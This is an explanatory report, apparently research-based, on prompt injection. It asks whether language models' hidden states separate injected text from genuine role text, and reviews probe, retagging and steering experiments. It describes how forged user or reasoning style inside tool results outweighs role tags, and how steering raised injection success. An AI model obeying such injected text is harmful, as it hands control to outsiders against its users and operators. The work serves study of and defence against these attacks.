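# Whether language models separate injected text from genuine role text in their internal representations

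## Roles, tags and hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens before it. Chat assistants run on such models, as do agents, in which the model can also call tools such as a web browser. Software feeds the model text from the company that deploys it, the person who uses it, and whoever wrote the web pages and files it opens. All of this text reaches the model as one sequence, in which special tokens called role tags mark which party each stretch belongs to. Developers train models to give some parties more authority than others.

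Prompt injection attacks this arrangement, and it succeeds when the model obeys text from a low-authority source as if it came from a higher one. Security researchers first studied it by counting how often it works. Some have since examined whether a forged user command in a web page produces the same internal representation as a real one. The answer affects the choice of defense. If the model represents the two differently but still obeys the forgery, it needs better training in which sources to obey, but it can't apply that training unless it can distinguish the sources.

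### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web article on bicycle repair. When the model starts to write its summary, its input is roughly a series of passages, each opened by a role marker. The system passage comes first and holds the operator's standing instruction to summarise pages accurately, and the user passage follows with the request. Next is a reasoning passage, a sentence or two in which the model concluded that it had to fetch the page, and then an assistant passage with the call to the browser. The tool passage contains the page itself, which may run to thousands of tokens of menus, adverts and article. The input ends with the marker that opens the model's next turn, and the model continues from there.

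A language model has only its trained weights and the input string to work from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, point out that if someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record of that exchange. People can tell their own thoughts from another person's speech because the two arrive by different routes. A model receives its earlier reasoning and a stranger's web page in the same string, and the tag is the only formal difference between them.

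Role tags began as a formatting habit among GPT-3 users, who typed speaker labels by hand in 2020. This worked because the model had been trained on enough written dialogue to continue the pattern with an answer. ChatGPT turned the labels into structural tags in 2022, and developers later added roles for tool results and reasoning as engineering needs came up.

Outsiders normally cannot insert a real tag. The provider's software adds the tags around the text it receives, and if a user or a web page spells one out, the software converts the characters into several ordinary tokens instead of the single reserved one. An attacker can therefore copy the vocabulary, tone and layout of a user's message but not its tag, which makes the tag the one dependable sign of where a piece of text came from. The exception is someone who runs an open model on their own machine, since they control the whole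 string and can put tags where they like.

### What each role may command

Developers call the order of authority the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, rank the roles as system, developer, user and tool, and state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then

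Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower role can narrow the range of responses that a higher role allows, but it can never override the higher role. If the system text forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both instructions, so only the system instruction applies.

If the bicycle article included a sentence asking any AI reading it to answer in rhyme, a model could comply and still summarize the article. The intersection would therefore not be empty, and the formula alone would allow the rhyme. Ruling it out requires the further premise that tool results have no authority to give instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) states this premise explicitly. It treats a tool's output as information for the user's task, and a new requirement in that output as a violation of the hierarchy,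 even when the model could meet the requirement and still finish the task.

OpenAI publishes its own version of the hierarchy in the Model Spec, the rulebook for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that higher levels win in a conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes five levels, from root down to guideline, encoded by special role tokens. One version of the Model Spec, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treats quoted text in any message the same way as tool results, so the model must take instructions inside it as information rather than commands.

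The reasoning role is an odd case in this order. It belongs to no outside party, yet the model should trust it and act on its conclusions, because reasoning would be useless if the model had to redo it each time. The model would also trust any text it mistook for its own reasoning.

Wording alone doesn't determine whether a passage is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for a product's release date. The email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it is an instruction if the user has asked the model to respond to new emails. That instruction is still subject to higher-priority rules, and in this example the system text forbids sharing project details with outsiders.

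### Injection by the user and by the tool

Injected text enters through the user and tool roles, the two that outsiders can write to. A user message can imitate the operator's instructions or include invented replies in which the assistant has already agreed to something. Many jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) don't imitate another role, so they are outside the scope of this report. In the tool channel, the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only to a page, file or email that the agent will open. The request for rhyme is a harmless example, but an attacker could use the same mechanism to steal a private file by telling the agent to upload it.

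Models are least likely to resist injected instructions that are harmless. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations through 1,824 scenarios in which a tool result carries an instruction the user never gave. With each type of requirement weighted equally, the models kept to the user's task in 69.6% of cases on average. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions that merely changed the format of the answer, such as its language, only 49.8% of the time. Resistance varied widely between models, from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

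### Hidden states, directions and probes

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The first vector comes from a lookup table with one entry per token, so the word "answer" starts with the same vector in a user's request and in a web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes to change this, and contrasts the current design with ordinary computers, which keep executable and non-executable memory apart.

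The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention step updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms each vector on its own. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The network must use context to infer anything the hidden state holds about the text's role. That context includes both the tag, which may be thousands of tokens back, and the wording of the passage, and nothing in the standard architecture gives the tag priority.

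Many properties of text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space of vectors. Average the hidden states of many French sentences, subtract the average for English ones, and the result is a vector w that points from English towards French. For a new hidden state h, the dot product w·h then measures how far h lies along that direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such directions from labelled examples while the network itself stays frozen. With several classes it computes

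probabilities = softmax(Wh + b),

where W holds one direction per class, b holds one offset per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) studies how Llama-3.1-8B handles prompts with two incompatible demands, such as a system instruction to write at least ten sentences and a user instruction to write fewer than five. Zeng took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict whether the reply would satisfy the higher-ranking demand, the lower-ranking one or neither. The probes scored above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and accuracy rose steeply up to about the tenth layer. But because the labels recorded which demand won, the probes cannot show who the model took to be speaking. Researchers need probes trained on role labels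 to find that out, and those are hard to interpret because text with a user tag usually also reads like something a user would write.

### Misperception or disobedience

Suppose a model summarizes a web page in rhyme because the page contains an instruction to rhyme. The model may have misperceived the source of the instruction. In that case, its hidden states represented the instruction as user text, and the model followed it as it should follow a user's instruction. Alternatively, the hidden states may have correctly represented the instruction as part of a tool result, and the model complied anyway. "Misperceived" here refers only to what the hidden states encode and implies nothing about experience. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue for misperception, which they call role confusion, and note that outputs alone cannot show which explanation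 is right.

The behavioural study *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory but harmless demands, such as writing in all capitals and writing in all lower case. The system message contained the demand that should take priority, and the user message contained the conflicting one. The six models tested, all from 2024, followed a single demand 74.8 to 90.8% of the time, depending on the model. When the demands conflicted, they satisfied only the system message's demand 9.6 to 45.8% of the time. The models may not have distinguished system text from user text internally, or they may have done so without having learned to give system text more weight. Part of the result has another cause, since every model favoured lower case regardless of which message contained that demand.

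Llama-3.1-70B remarked on the contradiction in 20.3% of its replies, and in 37.7% of those it followed the user's demand anyway. These figures don't settle whether the model knowingly disobeyed the system instruction, because a model can notice that two instructions clash without registering which one came from the system. Geng and colleagues leave the underlying mechanism open.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, designed a cleaner comparison. They take a task s, some data d and a stray question x, and run the model g twice, once with the question among the data and once with it among the instructions. The separation score is the expected difference between the two output distributions:

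sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ].

Researchers cannot directly compute how well a model separates instructions from data, so they estimate it using questions whose answers contain a telltale word. For example, a text for sentiment analysis might end by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. Among the cases where the telltale word appears when the question is placed in the instructions, the score is the percentage where the word is absent when the question is placed in the data. Without special prompting, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%.

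Zverev and colleagues concede a weakness in these numbers. The models had no separate slot for data, so the user message stood in for it, and developers train models to answer user messages. A model that answers the crow question there may have identified the role correctly. Better prompting raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though there is some doubt about this result because GPT-4 had helped to write the test. The gain also fits both explanations, because the prompt may have sharpened the model's representation of the source or just added instructions for handling it. Training results are ambiguous in the same way. Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, which shows that training improves obedience but not what it changes inside the model.

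Kariyappa and Suh get closer to the cause of these failures by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. They sort failures by the first step that goes wrong: the model overlooks or misstates a relevant instruction, resolves the conflict wrongly, or resolves it correctly but then writes a reply that contradicts its own conclusion. On safety tasks, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were of the last kind, which is about the clearest sign of disobedience that written reasoning can provide. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly. That category doesn't distinguish a model that attributes an instruction to the wrong source from one that knows the source but ranks it wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh also acknowledge that the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect the model's computation.

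### Three meanings of "separate"

The claim that a model separates injected text from genuine role text can mean three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Separation can mean that some classifier can identify the text's source from the hidden states. This is the weakest claim, but it is enough for an external injection detector. It is also probably the easiest to satisfy, since the tag is in the input and attention can carry information about it forward.

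Separation can mean that the feature the model uses for role takes different values for forged and genuine role text. Probe scores alone cannot establish this, because a probe might detect a trace of the tool tag in a direction that no later layer uses, while the feature that determines whether the model obeys depends on the passage's wording. Researchers can get stronger evidence from steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states during a run and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

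Separation can also mean that behaviour depends on the true source, so that when the same words move from one role to another, the response changes as the hierarchy requires. Zverev and colleagues' score is intended to measure this. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions, is a less direct measure, because a model can refuse an attack for reasons unrelated to its source. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GLM 5 resisted 90.8% of injected attempts to extract protected information but only 38.0% of those that altered the format, although both kinds arrived in tool results. The model may have learned to treat certain requests as dangerous wherever they come from. Ye and colleagues call this attack memorization and suspect that much current robustness depends on it. They cite red-teaming in which people who could rephrase their attacks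 succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks.

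## How a probe is trained to read the role a model assigns to a token

A role probe takes the hidden state of a single token and returns a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues introduced it to measure role confusion. A classifier trained on hidden states from real chats, with each token labeled by the role its tag states, could score almost perfectly from the wording alone, because tag and style always go together in those chats. If an attacker wrote a command in a web page to sound like a user, this classifier would only confirm that it does.

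### The same text in every tag

Ye and colleagues instead keep the text constant and vary the tag. They take 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of text for training language models, and leave out anything written as a conversation. They wrap each passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn, which gives about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens, per model. An advert for a barbecue class, for example, appears with the same wording under all five tags, so the probe can identify the role only from what the tags changed in the hidden states.

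A probe could still learn to recognise the assistant role by its distance from the reasoning marker, because many reasoning models put the reasoning passage inside the assistant's turn, always before the visible answer. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues fill the reasoning passage with random text of varying length and discard the filler's hidden states. For every other role, they put a matching amount of filler at the start of the sequence, so that the content sits at comparable positions in all five copies.

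The scraped text is not fully neutral, because agents receive web pages as tool results. An advert is therefore ordinary input in tool tags but bizarre in reasoning tags. The same advert appears in every class, so the probe can't separate the classes by the text alone. But it learns how each tag affects text that already resembles tool output, and the tags may affect other text differently.

### From hidden state to Userness

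At each layer ℓ, Ye and colleagues fit a separate multinomial logistic regression, which is the statistical name for the softmax classifier described earlier:

P_ℓ(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k).

Here w_r and b_r are the direction and offset for role r at that layer, and the sum runs over every role k on the list. Userness is P_ℓ(user | h), and CoTness (for reasoning, or chain of thought), Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are defined the same way. The probe is fitted only on content tokens, because the tag tokens directly identify the role. Ye and colleagues report the middle layers by default, citing work including Belinkov's 2022 article on probing classifiers for the view that meaning is easiest to read there.

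Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and wrote out the quantity that the fitting minimises:

½‖W‖² + C Σᵢ −log P(rᵢ | hᵢ).

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the true tag rᵢ of training token i. The term ½‖W‖² grows with the size of the weights and discourages the probe from fitting quirks of the training text. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. Ye and colleagues searched for the best value of C between 10⁻⁴ and 10³.

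As an example with invented numbers, suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the list has two roles, user and tool. Fitting has produced w_user = (½, ½) and w_tool = (−½, −½), with both offsets at zero. A word from the barbecue advert, in user tags, has the hidden state (1, 1). Its user score is ½ + ½ = 1 and its tool score is −1. Since e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, its Userness is 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37), or 88%, and its Toolness is 12%. The same word in tool tags has the hidden state (−1, −1), and the two percentages swap.

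### Two validity tests

Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it identifies both the tag on neutral text held out of training and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though its training data included no conversations.

Testing the probe on held-out text helps detect whether it has merely memorised its training passages. Each passage exists in several copies, so whole documents must be held out for this to work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors that rebuilt the probe independently, splits its data this way, with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for validation. Ye and colleagues also cite Hewitt and Liang (2019) on a related concern, that a probe may succeed because of its own flexibility rather than structure in the model. To address this, they compare the probe's scores with other evidence, such as tags, style and the success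 of attacks.

The conversations matter because a probe can behave unpredictably on a new kind of text. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that a probe trained to tell AI-written from human-written news also separated the two in chats, but in reverse, tending to rate the human text as more AI-like. A role probe trained on adverts and articles could fail on dialogue in the same way.

The probes mostly identified the correct role in ordinary conversations. In a two-turn gpt-oss-20b chat about growing tomatoes, reasoning tokens averaged 85% CoTness, while user and assistant tokens averaged 3% and 5%. User tokens scored 74% Userness, and assistant tokens scored 96% Assistantness. Ye and colleagues also took 200 conversations from two public collections, kept the human messages, and had each of four models write its own replies. User text in user tags scored from 83.6% Userness for Qwen3-30B-A3B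 to 99.7% for gpt-oss-20b. Assistant text in assistant tags scored between 92.7% and 100% Assistantness.

These good results don't show whether the probe responds to the tag or to the style of the text in a conversation. The two agree in every correctly tagged chat, so a probe that responded only to style would also pass. The requirement may even favour such probes, because it rejects any direction that tracks the tag on neutral text but fails to do so in real dialogue, where other differences are stronger.

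The method also works only if a linear classifier can separate the roles. In their less technical account of the work, Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant are strongly linearly separable in every model they tested, but that this is less common for reasoning. Their most detailed CoTness results come from gpt-oss-20b, which separates all the roles unusually well.

### What the percentages mean

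A probe divides 100% among a fixed list of roles. It has no option for "none of these", so even a poem or a table of numbers gets a share for each role. The shares also depend on which roles are listed. If we add a third role, reasoning, to the invented example and it scores 0 at the same token, Userness falls from 88% to 67% although the hidden state hasn't changed. The formula also gives more extreme shares as a hidden state moves further out, so a token at (3, 3) would get a Userness of 99.8% even if no training token had ever been near that point.

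Published scores are hard to compare when probes use different lists of roles. Ye and colleagues computed four role scores for the tomato chat, but for the larger sample they put chance at about 33%, which implies three roles. The Userness of correctly tagged user text in gpt-oss-20b was 74% in the tomato chat and 99.7% in the sample. Some of that gap may come from the different lists, though the texts also differed.

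Researchers can avoid part of the problem by subtracting one role's score from another's before the softmax, because adding scores for other roles does not change that difference. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of steering as a defence, subtracts the tool score from the user score. In gpt-oss-20b, injected text scored as more tool-like than user-like in 96% of samples, yet successful attacks still had higher values than failed ones. A probe can therefore help identify riskier injections even when it scores them as closer to the correct role.

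Two tokens with the same scores can have very different hidden states. In the invented example, (2, −1) and (½, ½) both give a Userness of 73%. A softmax depends only on the differences between role scores, so a probe with five roles reads at most four directions. The Qwen model in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, which leaves at least 2,044 directions in which two tokens could differ without affecting a five-role probe. Ye and colleagues write that tagged reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning map to the same internal feature, but they acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they qualify "the same" as the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

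The part of a representation that the probe doesn't read can be large. Owain Mogford, a red-teamer who replicated the study on a single consumer graphics card, compared forged reasoning with a reworded version that kept the argument but lost the style. About 95% of the difference between their representations lay outside the probe's role axis. One of the study's authors replied that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the model's role feature and don't cause it. On that view, a Userness of 80% measures the role feature but gives little information about how the model computes the role.

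A different training method might also find a different direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used three standard methods to find a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that predicts whether the model will follow the system's or the user's side of a conflict. At their best layers, the methods reached accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%, but their directions barely resembled one another. The average cosine similarity between pairs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. Two random directions in a space of that size would average about 0.01. These probes predict which side the model will follow rather than a token's role, but high accuracy doesn't establish that a role probe has found the model's only, or main, representation of role either.

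Balp-Straffon and colleagues also show how much a probe's apparent success depends on the baseline. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probes had found a real pattern. But a classifier without access to the hidden states reached 80% using only the type of conflict, the prompt styles and which side made which demand. Measured against that classifier, the hidden states added at most 17 points of accuracy, compared with 47 when measured against the shuffled labels.

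A low Toolness can't prove that the model has lost track of a tool tag. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) used linear probes to look for adversarial content in user messages and tool descriptions, and found less separation in the tool channel than its hypothesis predicted. The study notes that the signal could lie outside the hidden states or take a form that no linear probe can read. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a milder version of this problem for deception, where a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

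### Crossing tag and style

Ye and colleagues argue that, by construction, their probes can detect only role tags. When a probe nevertheless responds to style in mistagged text, they conclude that the model encodes style and tag as the same signal. But the construction does not guarantee that a probe detects only tags. Style never varied with the label during training, so training did not penalise a probe for also responding to style. Similarly, Ye and colleagues equalised position across the training classes, but Systemness still depended heavily on how early a token came.

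Extending the invented example shows what might go wrong. Suppose a user tag adds (1, 1) to the hidden state and a tool tag subtracts (1, 1). User-like style adds (3, 0), and tool-like style subtracts (3, 0). Neutral text has no style contribution, so the probe is unchanged.

| Text | Hidden state | Userness | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User style, user tag | (4, 1) | 99% | 1 |
| User style, tool tag | (2, −1) | 73% | −1 |
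| Tool style, user tag | (−2, 1) | 27% | 1 |
| Tool style, tool tag | (−4, −1) | 1% | −1 |

The probe classifies a user-style command inside tool tags as user text, even though the second coordinate identifies the tag correctly in every row. The representation fully preserves the information about the tag, but a probe trained on neutral text fails to detect it because the probe's direction mixes that information with style.

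A role's tag and its matching style probably share a direction. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces this large, so a direction learned from tags is unlikely to respond strongly to the matching style for several roles by chance. It is still unclear whether the tag is also represented elsewhere.

To test whether a trace of the tag survives in the model's internal representations, researchers would take real user messages, reasoning, replies and tool results, put each of them in every tag, and train a probe to name the tag. Style would then vary independently of the tag, so training would penalise any direction that relied on style. If the probe could name the tag on new mistagged text, the trace would have survived, at least in a form that an external detector could use. If the probe's accuracy fell to chance, the trace would be gone or no longer linear. Even a successful probe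 would not show whether the model itself uses the trace.

Edelman and colleagues instead removed style altogether. They filled fake conversations with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, kept the real tags, and trained a probe on all layers together to separate tool text from user and assistant text. This probe detected injections better than the best of more than 100 rebuilt versions of the original probe. The best rebuilt version used layer 60, three roles and C = 1,000 for Qwen3.5-27B, but all layers, all roles and C = 0.01 for Gemma 4 31B, so the choice of settings clearly matters. Because random text has no style that could contradict its tag, training on it doesn't teach a probe to ignore style any more than training on adverts does. The probe still responds to injected text that imitates a user, which is why it works as a detector.

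Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closer to the crossed design in *Readable Before Actionable*. They took 60 short commands, such as a request to add two numbers, and presented each both as something to carry out and as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. With six sets of paraphrases, this made 1,440 prompts per model. In the hardest test, they reversed the pairing of role and quotation marks between training and evaluation, so a probe relying on the marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

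The hidden states therefore encode whether a command is to be executed or summarised, and not just the punctuation that usually marks the difference. But every prompt in the experiment by Yu and colleagues was a user message, and the words around the command determined its status, so the experiment didn't test whether the model follows the role tag or the writing style when they conflict. The competing cue was also much weaker, since quotation marks change a sentence far less than a switch from the style of a web page to the style of a user.

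## What happens inside when text carries the wrong tag

Ye and colleagues moved text into tags where it didn't belong and read the role probes again to test whether the probes' high scores come from the tag or from the style of the text. They did this for one short chat about gardening, then for 200 conversations on four open models.

### One conversation under three taggings

In the gardening chat, a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The model reasons briefly and answers with tips on light, water and fertiliser. The user, who lives in Austin, Texas, then asks where and when to plant, and the model reasons and answers again. Ye and colleagues made three versions of this text: one with the original tags, one with no role tags, and one with a single pair of user tags around everything, including the model's reasoning and replies. They ran each version through the model and recorded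 the hidden states at the middle layer.

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User messages | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Replies | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the reasoning tags lowered CoTness by about two points, and user tags didn't lower it at all. In user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% Userness and the replies 1%. The probes were trained only on differences between tags, so Ye and colleagues argue that the scores should have dropped to noise without the tags. They conclude that the model has no separate features for text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. In their less technical account, they add that style activates the shared direction much more strongly than the tag does, so it outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

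"Style" here loosely means whatever kept these scores up. Both reasoning passages open with "The user wants", which refers to the user in the third person and so indicates that someone else is writing. The experiment also left the turns in order, so the passages appear where reasoning normally does, between a question and its answer. Spacing is another cue. In gpt-oss-20b's chat format, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so its first word is usually "The" without a leading space, which is a different token from the "The" in the middle of a sentence. Ye and colleagues found that the spaceless token alone strongly raises CoTness. The experiment therefore doesn't show that manner of writing would be enough without the other cues. This limits the claim about the model but makes little difference to security, because an attacker can copy all of these cues.

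The result for reasoning text here also comes from two passages in one conversation, and the model tested separates the roles unusually well. The larger experiment covers only user and assistant text.

### Two hundred conversations in tool tags

For the larger sample, Ye and colleagues wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags, where the text of a web page appears when an agent opens it. They sorted the tokens by their original role and averaged the scores for each role. If the tags determined the role, user messages in tool tags would score about 0% Userness and 100% Toolness. The last column below shows average Userness divided by average Toolness, before and after the wrapping.

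| User messages | Userness, user tags | Toolness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags | Userness ÷ Toolness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% | over 1,900 → 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 23 → 8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 17 → 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 20 → 4 |

The probes still favoured the user role by a wide margin in all four models. The models' own replies kept even higher scores for their original role:

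| Replies | Assistantness, assistant tags → tool tags | Toolness, assistant tags → tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.8% → 85.1% | 0.1% → 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% → 93.4% | 0.0% → 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 99.8% → 97.6% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.7% → 90.4% | 0.5% → 7.2% |

Changing the tags clearly affected the models' hidden states. Toolness rose in every row of the tables, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B the ratio of average Userness to average Toolness fell from about 20 to about 4. Ye and colleagues conclude from the gardening chat that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning the space of those hidden states, and they present the larger sample as confirmation across models. Read literally, that claim is too strong for these results.

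Ratios are a better guide to the size of that trace than percentages are. From the formula for the probe,

ln(Userness / Toolness) = (w_user − w_tool)·h + (b_user − b_tool).

If style and tag each add their own vector to the hidden state h, their contributions add in the logarithm of this ratio, so each multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. Percentages hide this near 0 and 100, where a large change in h barely moves the score. Suppose that in Qwen the user tag raises the ratio by the same factor by which the tool tag lowers it. User style alone would then give a ratio of about 9, which the user tag would multiply by 2.3 and the tool tag would divide by 2.3. The tool tag therefore shifts the ratio in the right direction, but much less than the division by 9 needed to balance the two roles.

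By the same arithmetic, the wrong tag had, if anything, a larger effect on the replies than on user messages. In Qwen, the replies' ratio of Assistantness to Toolness fell from about 185 to about 13, a factor of roughly 15, compared with a factor of 5 for user messages. The replies kept their high scores because they started further from the tool role. Ye and colleagues, however, describe assistant-style text as even more resistant to the wrong tag, and call the tags "nearly invisible" to the model's role perception. The ratio for user messages in gpt-oss-20b fell more than two-hundredfold, by far the most of the four models, although the model appears unaffected by its tags in the gardening chat. That figure is rough because it depends on a Toolness that rounds to zero.

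All of these ratios come from averages. An average Toolness of 19.5% could mean that every token scored near 20%, or that a fifth of the tokens scored near 100% and the rest near zero. In the second case, the tag would have overridden the style on some tokens, and it would be useful to know which. The sample also contains no genuine tool results, so it doesn't show how high Toolness gets when tag and style both match the tool role. If real search results in tool tags scored only 60%, then 19.5% would be about a third of that level.

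Along the direction that the probe reads, style outweighs the tag in all four models, and the tag shifts the result without reversing it. This doesn't show that the models have no boundary between injected and genuine role text, but it does weaken a defence that relies on the tag, because an attacker only needs to control the style.

### Whether the tag recovers in later layers

The middle layer might be too early to show the tag's full effect. A model's representations could reflect the wording at first and the tag later, after attention has carried more information forward from it. To check this, Ye and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and plotted average Userness and Assistantness across each model's layers, with one curve for each tagging.

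Ye and colleagues report that the curve for mistagged text closely follows the curve for correctly tagged text in all four models. If the tags acted as secure containers, the two curves would separate sharply. The curve for text without tags often lies between them. This order fits the paper's description of tags as weak offsets to a dominant style vector, since the correct tag raises the score slightly, the tool tag lowers it slightly, and untagged text gets neither shift. The order is also further evidence that the tags have some effect, because if they had none, there would be no reason for the untagged curve to fall between the other two so often.

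The untagged curve shows that the probes recovered the original roles with high accuracy from the bare text. A three-role probe should give each role about 33% if the text carries no information about its role.

By this measure, the tag doesn't regain its influence in later layers. But each layer has its own probe with its own direction, so a flat curve doesn't establish that one role feature persists from layer to layer. Later layers are also harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues note in their less technical account that where a model generates text, its hidden states have to both predict the next token and hold what the model has understood, and that in later layers the prediction obscures the rest. The numbers also depend on the layer. In his replication on gpt-oss-20b, Mogford got about 87% for the effect of style at layer 8 but only about 67% at layer 12. Comparing whole sets of hidden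 states without a probe avoids the dependence on a fitted direction.

### The quotation objection

Suppose an agent is summarising a web page that contains an old chat between a customer and a help desk. The model has to work out that the customer wrote "I'd like to cancel my order" and the help desk wrote the next line, even if it never obeys text on web pages. If its hidden states represent the customer's role along the same direction as a real user tag, a role probe will measure high Userness even though the model hasn't mistaken the customer for its user.

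The retagging experiments closely resemble this case. Each one puts an entire conversation inside a tool result or a user message, and a conversation depicts a user speaking. The scores may therefore reflect who is depicted as the speaker rather than whose authority applies. In the gardening chat, a sentence about what "the user wants" inside a user message would most sensibly be read as part of a pasted log of someone's earlier session. High CoTness would then correctly describe the quoted text. The experiment can't test this reading, because Ye and colleagues measured only hidden states there, and the chat contains no forged command that the model could have obeyed.

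The probe's training doesn't settle whether its direction tracks who is speaking, whose authority applies, or a mixture of the two, because the training passages never separate them. Text under a real user tag is always spoken by a user and carries that user's authority. There is also reason to expect the depicted speaker to show up strongly in the model's representations, because predicting the next word of a quoted chat depends on who is talking in the quotation, and much less on the tag around the whole page.

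Ye and colleagues have evidence against this objection. In their attacks, higher role scores went with higher success rates, which suggests that the scores have some connection with authority. In a follow-up experiment on gpt-oss-20b, *steering role confusion*, the researchers recorded the model's hidden states for the same injected command under a user label and under a tool label. Adding the difference to the hidden states of the tool-labelled command raised the attack's success rate from nearly zero to nearly 80%. But a label also depicts a speaker, so the model may obey whoever it represents as speaking, because its training rarely required it to distinguish a depicted user from a real one. If so, the objection is right about what the probe measures, but that representation can still lead the model to obey injected commands.

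A direct test would measure Userness and compliance while keeping the words of a command fixed inside a tool result and varying the frame around them. In one frame, the command is part of a finished exchange between two other people. In the other, it addresses the assistant now. If Userness were high in both frames but the model complied only in the second, Userness would track the depicted speaker. If Userness and compliance were both lower in the first frame, Userness would track something much closer to authority. If both were high in both frames, depicting the speaker as a user would be enough to make the model comply.

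It would also be useful to test the reverse case, in which a real user pastes a web article into a message and asks for a summary. The article has a user tag but does not have the authority of an instruction. A probe for authority should give the article's sentences low Userness, while a probe that responds mainly to the tag would not.

Probes trained by Yu and colleagues may detect the missing signal. They could tell a command to be executed from the same command quoted for summary, though only within user messages. Running such a probe on the retagged conversations would show whether the model still represents the user's questions as something to act on when they are inside a tool result. If it represented them as quoted material while Userness stayed high, it would be representing who appears to be speaking separately from whether to act on the words. Harmless comparison texts would also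 help, since an old chat log with no attack in it may score as high as an injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* already pairs attacks with benign text built from the same templates.

### Position and Systemness

The system role has no single recognisable style, since operators can write instructions in any style, but it characteristically comes at the start of the input. Ye and colleagues used this fact to study why exchanging the contents of the system and user messages often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, although the instruction hierarchy requires it to change. Earlier explanations included attention fading over long inputs and, from Wang and colleagues in 2025, models treating position as a stand-in for priority.

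For this test, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed all the tags and shuffled the turns. At token 100 they inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, which begins with the statement that the model is ChatGPT, in genuine system tags. If the tag determined Systemness, the score would jump there.

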